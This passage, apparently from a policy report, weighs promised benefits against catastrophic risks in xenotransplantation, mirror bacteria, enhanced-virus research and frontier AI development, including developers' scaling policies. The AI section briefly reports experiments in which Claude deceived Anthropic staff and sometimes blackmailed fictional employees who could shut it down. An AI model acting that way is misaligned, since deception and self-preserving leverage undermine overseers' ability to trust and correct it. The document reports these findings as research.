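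Gene editing improved that case. In 2015 researchers disabled all 62 copies of the retrovirus in a line of pig cells, and in 2017 they reported live piglets without working copies. This is the kind of new evidence the second check requires, since the editing removes a known source of danger. It does not remove other viruses. In 2022 a man in Maryland received a pig heart carrying a pig herpesvirus that screening of the animal had missed. He died two months later, and the virus may have contributed. The virus is not known to infect human cells, and nobody is known to have caught it from him, but the case showed that a pig can pass screening and still carry a virus.

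The medical benefit has meanwhile become real. Kuta (2026) reports in *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive* that a pig kidney implanted in early 2025 kept Tim Andrews off dialysis for a record 271 days. He later received a human kidney, which was the first time doctors had used a pig organ as a bridge to a human one. Miller (2026) quotes researchers in *Pig kidney functions for record 271 days inside man awaiting human transplant* who see such transplants as a way to spare patients dialysis while they wait for a human kidney. One success cannot show how long pig kidneys usually last.

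Larger trials began in the same period. In February 2025 the FDA cleared a United Therapeutics trial to start with six patients and expand to as many as fifty, and surgeons performed its first transplant later that year. In September the FDA cleared a 33-patient trial by eGenesis, the company that supplied Andrews's kidney. eGenesis disables the retrovirus, while United Therapeutics makes ten genetic changes aimed at rejection and organ growth, leaves the retrovirus active, and relies on screening. Gene editing therefore can't fully explain why regulators allowed the trials. They also accepted some remaining risk because earlier patients had shown no sign of infection with the retrovirus.

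Under federal guidelines issued in 2001, doctors should monitor recipients for life and keep samples and records for fifty years. Recipients and their intimate contacts should not give blood. These rules protect other people only if the patient follows them, and volunteers in medical research normally have the right to withdraw at any time. A patient who feels well after ten years can stop attending checkups, and a doctor cannot lawfully make him return. Partners and nurses can at least learn about the danger, but most of the people an epidemic would reach cannot.

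On the whole, hope for patients led regulators to tolerate a risk they had examined, and they loosened the limits as better tests and cleaner animals became available. They ruled out apes and monkeys because pigs were a safer source of organs, and the United Therapeutics trial is for people who cannot have a human transplant or are unlikely to get one in time. Researchers published the alarming 1997 result promptly. The weakest point, which Bach and his colleagues identified, is still that the public shares the risk but had little part in the decision.

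### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would contain the reversed form of every such molecule.

Mirror molecules are medically attractive because the body's enzymes fit natural molecules and have trouble binding to mirror ones. A mirror version of a protein drug might therefore last longer and provoke fewer immune reactions. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria as a strong candidate. Ornes reports that they imagined the microbes producing new drugs. The foundation soon awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, for work towards cells that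 researchers could "safely deploy", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). Chinese and German agencies also funded mirror biology.

In 1992, after chemists made the first mirror-image protein, other chemists at Purdue University pointed out that an escaped mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life. The possibility seemed too remote to pursue. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended the 2019 meeting, told Ornes that "there was not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room". Nobody had estimated the risk, and the absence of these specialists is the clearest sign in any of the three cases that enthusiasm had weakened scrutiny.

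The scrutiny came from outside the field. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, began paying the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study such dangers. In 2022 he shared his worries with David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, who could not reassure him. A larger group then spent months trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. The group included Glass and Kate Adamala, who had shared in the 2019 funding.

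In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues concluded in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they were safe. They argued that immune systems, which recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, might fail to notice a mirror bacterium or make antibodies against it. The viruses that kill natural bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, some of which are common in the environment and inside animals. If all this held, the bacterium could spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in many kinds of plants and animals, including people.

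They also considered whether scientists could make a bacterium that survived only on a chemical absent from nature. The bacterium might evolve to live without the chemical, and anyone who obtained it could remove the safeguard through engineering. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems with them.

The promised medicines counted for little in the final judgement on mirror bacteria, because chemists can already make mirror molecules without a living cell. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* also argues that current chemical methods can meet any medical use of mirror proteins and nucleic acids. The benefit of the bacteria is therefore only the money they would save compared with chemical methods. If they saved $1 billion a year, that would be equivalent to saving 100 lives at $10 million per statistical life. If an escape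 could kill all eight billion people, the highest tolerable chance of that happening would be 1 in 80 million a year, even without counting future generations, and nobody can show that the risk is that small.

Adamala and Glass, in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, describe themselves as passionate defenders of free research who had looked forward to seeing mirror cells succeed. Scientists seldom argue against their own projects, so these two are less likely to be biased towards alarm. Others involved may have had that bias. Open Philanthropy looks for catastrophic risks and helps to fund the nonprofit that now leads discussion of mirror life.

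Several scientists dispute the danger or its urgency. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science. Other critics point out that some natural sugars occur in both mirror forms, even on germs, and that immune systems recognise both. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that the threat was "about position 382 on my list". The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records that participants in a 2025 workshop disagreed about whether mirror organisms could survive outdoors, and that some stressed how little evidence there was.

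These doubts are reasonable, and researchers can safely test part of the argument by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, but they cannot release a mirror bacterium to see what happens. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn that containment might become impossible as soon as an experiment first succeeds. Small trials are usually justified because they reveal harm while people can still withdraw, but that reasoning does not apply here.

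The harder dispute is over the *ribosome*, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome working outside any cell could make long mirror proteins more efficiently than chemistry can. In Undark's *Reflecting on the Risks of 'Mirror Life'* (2025), one of the scientists behind the December warning suggested that researchers might build one within a decade and use it to make the medicines without creating mirror bacteria, but that it might also be a step towards a living mirror cell. Adamala would stop before building a mirror ribosome. Zhu would not, because he sees a large gap between a ribosome and an organism. Although Ellington has a low opinion of the threat, he suggested at the workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a sensible red line.

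Unlike a ban on mirror bacteria, a ban on mirror ribosomes could deprive patients of useful drugs. Adamala and colleagues asked for no new limits on most mirror-molecule research, but wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Regulators who want to go further and ban the ribosome should first ask how many useful drugs depend on it. If chemists can make nearly all of them without it at an affordable price, a ban would reduce the risk of mirror bacteria with little loss to patients.

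So far the main responses have been recommendations and funding decisions. UNESCO has called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation will not fund research that leads to one. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, urged countries to agree on red lines and create a global forum. Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. Because everyone would be exposed if mirror cells escaped, an international forum is a better answer to the fifth check than a decision by one country's scientists. Ordinary citizens, however, have had little part in the discussion.

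There is some time to decide. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) found no group known to be building a mirror organism, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might build one in ten to thirty years. But work on ordinary synthetic cells, which continues for good reasons of its own, would make a mirror organism easier to build. In July 2026, University of Minnesota researchers announced a synthetic cell that feeds, grows and divides, although *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* (Youmshajekian, 2026) reports that it breaks down after about five generations.

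Glass expects the promise of new medicines to be made again. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, he imagines a future drug company claiming that its mirror life is "completely safe" because the company will keep it contained. Such a company would have to name a medicine that only a living mirror cell could make, and explain how its safeguards would still work if a competitor wanted to remove them.

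## How were the benefits of enhanced-virus research weighed against its risks?

In 2011 two teams of virologists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped fund both studies. In nature H5N1 seldom infects people and does not pass easily between them, but the experiments suggested that it might evolve to spread more easily. This was *enhanced-pathogen research*, often called gain-of-function research, which makes a disease agent more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat.

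Supporters of enhanced-virus research hoped it would help prevent a pandemic, while critics feared it would start one. Their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of about 40 million, and nobody produced a usable estimate of the benefit. This made the comparison difficult, although it should have been easier than weighing electricity against reactor accidents because both sides were counting lives.

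### The advisory board changes its mind

Fauci and colleagues argued in the *Washington Post* on 30 December 2011 that enhanced-virus research was a risk worth taking. They warned that H5N1 could take an unprecedented toll if it spread among people as easily as seasonal flu. Knowing which mutations let the virus spread, they argued, would help health officials spot a dangerous strain earlier and help scientists find targets for drugs and vaccines.

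The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, was less confident. That December it recommended that the journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, it reversed itself, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared that year.

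The board had also learned more about the virus. Fouchier had first called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but he later explained that it spread less readily than seasonal flu and that no ferret had died after catching it through the air. Michael Imperiale, a board member, said the original paper had led the board to believe that airborne infection was lethal. The new information justified lowering the risk estimate, but it came from the scientist who wanted to publish. Only six ferrets had caught the virus through the air, so the true death rate could still be as high as 46%.

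Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to suspend such experiments. New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported in August that Fauci had urged them at a meeting to continue the pause until the government had consulted more widely. Fouchier wanted to resume because H5N1 could mutate in nature at any time. The voluntary pause ended in early 2013.

### Two estimates of the same risk

In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported three incidents in which dangerous material left its secure laboratories because staff wrongly thought it was safe to move. One involved H5N1. That October the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists already receiving federal money for such experiments to pause them voluntarily. Disease surveillance and vaccine programmes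 continued.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby supported the pause and tried to calculate the risk. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) started from four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of American work with dangerous agents, or about a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory per year. In models, an infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a global outbreak, so the yearly chance of a pandemic was about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory. Flu pandemics have infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and the paper assumed that the virus would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected.

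They estimated that each year of such work at one laboratory would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. The article gives 2 million as the lowest toll of a pandemic, which appears to be an error. If 24% of 7 billion people were infected and 1% of them died, the toll would be about 17 million. A 0.01% chance of 17 million deaths gives an expected 1,700 deaths, close to the published 2,000.

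In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), Fouchier recalculated the risk for his own laboratory, to which ten people had access, and adjusted almost every input.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a worker is infected, before special safeguards | 1 in 500 | below 1 in 7,000 | 14 times |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | no adjustment | cut to a tenth | 10 times |
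| Vaccination of staff | no adjustment | cut to 35% | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | no adjustment | cut to 20% | 5 times |
| Less virus shed by a treated worker | no adjustment | cut to 1% | 100 times |
| Quarantine | no adjustment | cut to 1% | 100 times |
| Virus adapted to ferrets rather than people | no adjustment | cut by half | 2 times |

Together, these reductions amount to a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread to others far less than once every 33 billion years. He did not estimate a death toll, but even if the resulting pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, his figure would imply an expected 0.04 deaths a year.

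His first adjustment relied on the fact that none of the four infections involved a virus. But even with no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 2,044, or 0.15% a year, only slightly below the original 0.2%.

Fouchier's largest reductions to the estimated risk, for quarantine and for reduced shedding of virus, are also the least well supported. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected that quarantine works only if somebody notices the exposure, and that many past exposures went unnoticed. They estimated from clinical studies that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not a hundred times. They added that the historical infection rate already included many vaccinated and treated workers, so Fouchier had counted some of this protection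 twice.

All of Fouchier's safeguards also apply only to accidents inside his laboratory. Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that someone mistakes a live sample for a harmless one and sends it elsewhere. If the sample has a 5% chance of infecting someone, and that infection has a 5% chance of spreading, a pandemic would follow about once every 4 million years. That is over 8,000 times as frequent as his highest estimate. If the pandemic killed 17 million people, the expected loss would be about four lives a year.

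Fouchier was right that a laboratory's sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff should lower its estimated risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted this and listed several reasons why their own figures might be too high. Their upper estimate assumes a virus that is extremely deadly and spreads as well as pandemic flu. But Fouchier's estimate assumes that a long series of safeguards work almost independently of each other, when a single unnoticed mistake could defeat most of them.

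### What the benefit would have to be

Fouchier also argued that natural flu pandemics, which have occurred about every 30 years, are far more likely than a laboratory escape. This supports the research only if it makes natural pandemics less deadly. If a typical pandemic kills a million people, the expected loss is about 33,000 lives a year. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, one laboratory would cause 2,000 expected deaths a year, so it would have to prevent 6% of natural pandemic deaths to offset them. On their highest estimate, even preventing all natural pandemic deaths would not be enough. Fouchier's estimate of the risk is so low that preventing slightly more than one in a million of those deaths would be enough.

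The research must also achieve more than other uses of the same money. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that the money could instead pay for safer laboratory studies, better surveillance or vaccine development. Proponents replied that any research may bring unexpected discoveries, but this is also true of the safer studies.

Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people, but that the experiments were still useful. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that doubt about whether ferret results apply to people also reduces the benefit. If only one in four such viruses were dangerous to people, the risk of the experiments would fall to a quarter, but officials who used the results to choose which natural strains to fight would pick the wrong ones at least three times out of four. Supporters therefore have to use the same assumption about how well ferrets predict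 effects in people when estimating both the benefit and the risk.

### The assessment and the rules that followed

The government had paused funding partly to obtain a proper assessment, and NIH commissioned one from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. The firm found that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict reliably how often accidents would infect workers, so it mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones. Such a comparison can show that an altered strain is ten times as risky as a natural one, but not how large either risk is. The firm described the benefits without quantifying them, and it also lacked the data to estimate the likelihood of a deliberate release.

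In 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. It also found that some of the resulting knowledge could not be obtained any other way. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, adopted a review system in 2017, and NIH lifted the pause that December. Reviewers had to consider, among other criteria, whether the potential benefits justified the risks.

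By July 2025 NIH had sent only four projects through this review, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three became acceptable after researchers changed them or removed parts, and NIH did not fund the fourth. For two of the projects, the reviewers looked for a safer way to answer the same question and found none. HHS published too little for outsiders to tell whether NIH reviewed only four projects in more than seven years because such research is rare or because NIH was reluctant to classify work as needing review.

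New rules in May 2024 extended special review to more studies, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the new rules an A minus because they were clearer than the old ones. He was disappointed that the public would still not get detailed information about risky projects.

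Agencies had a year to apply the new rules. Before that year ended, on 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and replace the 2024 policy. NIH suspended the affected projects in June. Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed by September without a new policy. The suspension therefore continued without a settled definition of the research it was meant to stop.

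### What the research has contributed

The best evidence of a practical benefit comes from surveillance. CDC scientists have written that they sent teams to Cambodia partly because H5N1 samples there carried mutations that the ferret experiments had identified. They also used such mutations to judge the threat from H7N9, another bird flu. The research therefore influenced decisions, as Fauci and his colleagues had predicted.

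It is hard to establish whether the research improved the CDC's assessments of flu strains, since nobody knows if the strains that worried the agency were really more dangerous than others. The effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes. The 2009 pandemic virus killed at least 100,000 people, although it lacked a mutation that experts regarded as an important warning sign. Fouchier's own laboratory then showed that adding the mutation to that virus made no detectable difference. Lipsitch and Inglesby also found no sign that the 2012 papers had changed governments' preparations. Some countries were stockpiling H5N1 vaccines before the experiments.

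The H5N1 outbreak in American dairy cattle is a more recent test of the research's benefits. The GAO reports 41 confirmed human cases linked to dairy herds between 2024 and December 2025. The strain shows adaptations for spreading between mammals, and researchers are examining it for changes that might help it spread among people. Supporters can reasonably claim that these researchers know what to look for because of the earlier experiments. Critics can reply that a list of mutations is useful only once someone has collected samples. They can also point out that the virus had been spreading in cattle for months before anyone identified it there in March 2024. More testing of cows would have given an earlier warning without any enhanced virus. The GAO gives no example of a decision during the outbreak that the 2012 studies improved.

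Its auditors found even less agreement about vaccines and drugs. They reviewed scientific articles and policy reports and interviewed eight experts. Seven thought that gain-of-function research had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. One who thought it had helped said it allowed scientists to produce the COVID-19 virus quickly in cell cultures for testing a vaccine. One who disagreed said companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, and nobody knows whether a strain made in a laboratory will ever appear there.

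Part of this disagreement is about definitions. The GAO's definition covered any change to a microbe that could increase illness or death in people, even indirectly. Its examples include experimental vaccines that spread on their own among wild animals to protect them from Ebola. A benefit from that work would do little to justify making bird flu more transmissible. The experts also disagreed about whether a discovery must lead directly to a product to count as a benefit. Basic research often takes years to produce benefits, so requiring an approved vaccine within a few years would be too strict. But if supporters can credit an experiment with every later advance it might have contributed to, no result could count as evidence that the experiment wasn't useful.

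Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, with some favouring natural spread from animals and others a laboratory accident.

### The ban of July 2026

The replacement policy arrived more than a year after the order. In the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), officials argue that in some clear cases the potential benefits of research do not outweigh its potential risks, and that nobody should do such research anywhere. The policy bars federal money for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results:

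- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
- helping it to defeat immunity or a vaccine
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The ban applies only if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Vaccine makers have long adapted flu viruses to grow in eggs, which changes the hosts the viruses infect but tends to weaken them in people, so the ban should not cover this work. Testing whether a flu virus can become resistant to a new drug is a harder case. Doctors need to know how easily resistance arises before they rely on the drug, but a resistant strain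 could do serious harm if it escaped.

In a footnote, officials acknowledge that some research will help to develop medical products, and they ask reviewers to weigh that benefit against the possible harm. The policy is based on a general judgement that the benefits are too small, but its definition of banned work requires reviewers to judge each project separately. A reviewer who gives the footnote a lot of weight could approve many projects on the list, while one who reads the list literally could reject nearly all of them. Lipsitch, who has campaigned for tighter control for more than a decade, says in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

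A project that might produce one of the seven results can still get federal money once an independent government board confirms that the ban does not cover it. The board should normally decide within 90 days. In a public health or agricultural emergency, or where national security is at stake, an agency can ask for a decision within 30 days if the expected benefits exceed the risks. The faster review does not explicitly allow banned work.

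The policy also exempts research done purely on computers, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The rules apply once a federally funded scientist proposes to make the agent. Privately funded research is outside the ban for now, although institutions that receive federal money must report it. Officials say stopping such research altogether would require new legislation.

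The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are so broad that halting the research they cover would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that she thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

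The penalties are likely to discourage some research, whatever the intention. A scientist who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years, as can the institution, whereas reporting harmless work only delays it. Cautious scientists will therefore report too much or choose another subject, and nobody will be able to count the discoveries they would have made. Many of the microbiologists depend on this funding and so have an interest in the outcome, but they are also the people most likely to know what useful work the definition would cover.

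A ban can still be reasonable when the benefit is uncertain, because officials can make a better-informed decision later if people use the time to learn more about laboratory accidents or safer methods. The policy requires reports on how it is working and a review at least every four years, but it does not commission the accident data that Gryphon Scientific lacked in 2016. Without that data, officials may face the same uncertainty at the next review. Waiting also has a downside if a natural pandemic arrives first.

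The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the review board and until 17 November to issue guidance. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to appoint their own review committees. Suspended work does not restart automatically on any of these dates. It stays suspended until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists, so each missed deadline prolongs the suspension for projects that the board might approve. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed all potentially dangerous projects as paused until the agency had set its own requirements.

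### Both kinds of decision under the five checks

The process behind the permissive decisions was not very independent. NIH paid for the 2011 studies, and its leaders defended them in public. Fouchier, who produced the lowest risk estimate, disclosed that he had NIH funding and a related patent. The advisory board and the 2016 assessment were more independent, although NIH still decided which projects went to the later reviews. On the restrictive side, members of the new board must have no conflicts of interest. But the order declared a category of research dangerous before the board existed, and the NIH director had promised at his confirmation hearing to strengthen oversight, so officials had a political stake in finding the risk large.

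New evidence explains some of the permissive decisions. The advisory board reversed itself after receiving new facts about the ferrets, and the government waited for an assessment before ending the funding pause. The CDC's accidents also gave officials a good reason to begin that pause. Officials offer less evidence for the 2026 ban, citing no new accident figures or estimate of lives saved or lost to explain why they replaced case-by-case review with a prohibition. They may have become less willing to accept risk, rather than concluded that the risk is higher. They are entitled to do so, but they should then explain why the benefits they are giving up are worth less than before.

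Neither side compared the alternatives properly. When NIH funded the original experiments, there was no public answer to Lipsitch's question about what else the money could buy. The 2017 reviewers did ask whether a safer method existed. The ban comes with no explanation of why it is better than confining the riskiest experiments to a few exceptionally secure laboratories. A scientist had already suggested that option at the 2012 meeting, and it would preserve some of the benefit and make accidents easier to study.

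The older system is clearly not open enough. The GAO found that HHS agencies shared information about risks and safeguards with other federal officials but not with the public. In January 2026 it recommended that they publish more, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed. The new board must report its recommendations every year, without sensitive details. This would be an improvement if the reports explain the board's reasons.

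Almost everyone on Earth would be exposed to an escaped pandemic virus and could benefit from a better vaccine, but few people have had a say in the research. Fauci spoke of a broad public consultation in 2012. The 2026 policy only encourages universities to put local residents on their committees. People in other countries have no part in either process, and their governments may fund what the United States has stopped. One willing funder would be enough to bring back the risk, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse, and American scientists would have given up their share of any resulting discoveries.

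## How have promised gains affected the risks accepted from AI?

The leading AI developers have defended their work while conceding that it might end in catastrophe, whereas Ron Fouchier defended his ferret experiments by arguing that the risk was close to zero. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies kept building more capable systems, perhaps because they thought the promised benefits were worth the risk, or because they expected rivals to build the systems anyway.

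### What developers promise and what they concede

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the fullest account of the promised benefits. Amodei imagines AI systems that outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies. He guesses that they could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. Medicine might then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

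His estimate rests on his view that a much larger supply of talented researchers could make major biological discoveries ten times as often. These discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, occur about once a year and arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Amodei points out that the same few people often make several of them, and that biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. These examples suggest that talent matters, but they include only ideas that worked, and nobody knows how many equally promising ones would have failed after years of experiments. Amodei writes that he did not use a rigorous method to produce his list of cures.

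In a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei accepts that AI systems could develop destructive goals their makers never intended, a problem called misalignment. He denies, however, that theory alone shows disaster to be inevitable or even probable. After researchers trained Anthropic's model, Claude, on material suggesting that the company was evil, it deceived Anthropic's employees. In another experiment, it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down. Amodei also fears that AI could give a disturbed loner the skills of a trained virologist. He still thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully.

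The heads of the other two companies have made similar promises, and OpenAI has made similar concessions. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, reports that Sam Altman told a conference in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that great companies would come first. It adds that he then announced he had funded a venture in AI safety research, which became OpenAI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI warned that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could do grievous harm, but argued that the upside was so great that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help end disease within about a decade.

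OpenAI openly justifies a risk by citing a promised benefit. That benefit is a reason to develop the technology eventually, but not to develop it this year rather than after more safety research.

The promise of cures does less to justify Anthropic's work than Amodei's optimism suggests. In 2024 he wrote that market forces made many of AI's benefits seem inevitable, and in 2026 that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. If so, no single company can claim the whole benefit. Suppose Anthropic's work brings the cures forward by a month. About 170,000 people die each day, so even if AI ended all deaths as soon as it arrived, that month would save about 5 million lives. That would justify at most a 1-in-1,600 chance of killing all eight billion people. By the same reasoning, the company adds less risk than its own systems' dangers would suggest, because its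 rivals' systems would be dangerous too. Anthropic's case therefore depends mainly on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders than with only its competitors there.

### How competitors entered the safety policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, limited the risk from the company's own models regardless of what other developers did. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards ready before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026.

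Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. In biology, for example, Claude passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials take so long that developers have stronger models by the time the results arrive. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that AI made no significant difference to how many of 153 novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks, but the models they had tested were already out of date.

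None of these reasons is evidence that the models had become safer. Semafor reported that an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company aims to ensure that its models' benefits outweigh their harms. Every three to six months it must publish a risk report explaining whether, and why, it believes the benefits justify the risks. It may go ahead even if it judges that AI companies together impose a high risk, partly because its own systems add relatively little. In that case it must compare itself with competitors and describe the benefits of staying at the frontier. If this argument plays a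 major role, the company's board and a separate group of trustees must approve the report.

In two cases, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other cases too.

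In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, that allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for its new legal duties but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Google DeepMind similarly cautions in its 2025 framework that one developer's safeguards will protect society much less if others do not adopt them.

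The companies' argument has some merit, since a careful developer that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones. But every developer can make the same argument. Suppose five companies each add a 1% chance of catastrophe. The combined chance is about 4.9%, but each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would lower it by only about one percentage point. If society would tolerate a 2% chance in return for AI's possible benefits, each company's decision could look acceptable even though the total was more than twice the limit.

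### The companies' decisions in 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release an internal system it called Model 2, which seemed stronger than its best public model. But staff used Model 2 heavily, and the company did not slow development in general. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it never intends to release, so keeping Model 2 internal is weak evidence of caution.

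In the same report, Anthropic concluded that its continued development of AI passed a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the benefits the company cited. Most concern its conduct as a leading company, such as delaying the release of a powerful model, refusing to let customers use its systems for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, supporting safety laws and publishing information about risks. The list hardly mentions faster cures. Mowshowitz finds some merit in it but notes that Anthropic cannot be objective about it.

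The report also contains rough figures for the danger of a new type of biological or chemical weapon that does far more damage than COVID-19. For each group that might attempt this, Anthropic put the chances of an attempt and of success at 1% to 10% each. It put the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With ten such groups, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the overall range that Mowshowitz reports. He thinks even the top of this range is too low, because large states would probably try if they expected to succeed.

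Anthropic estimates that a 1% yearly chance of another disaster on the scale of COVID-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A weapon ten times as destructive, at the highest estimated probability of 0.2% a year, would mean about twice as much. The lowest estimate is 400 times smaller. To compare these losses with the benefits, Anthropic would also have to estimate how much of the danger comes from its own models. The range is so wide that the company could justify either continuing or stopping, depending on which estimate it chose.

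Safety concerns sometimes override commercial benefits. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, and Mowshowitz reports that the company paused training runs for two weeks after its own safety failures.

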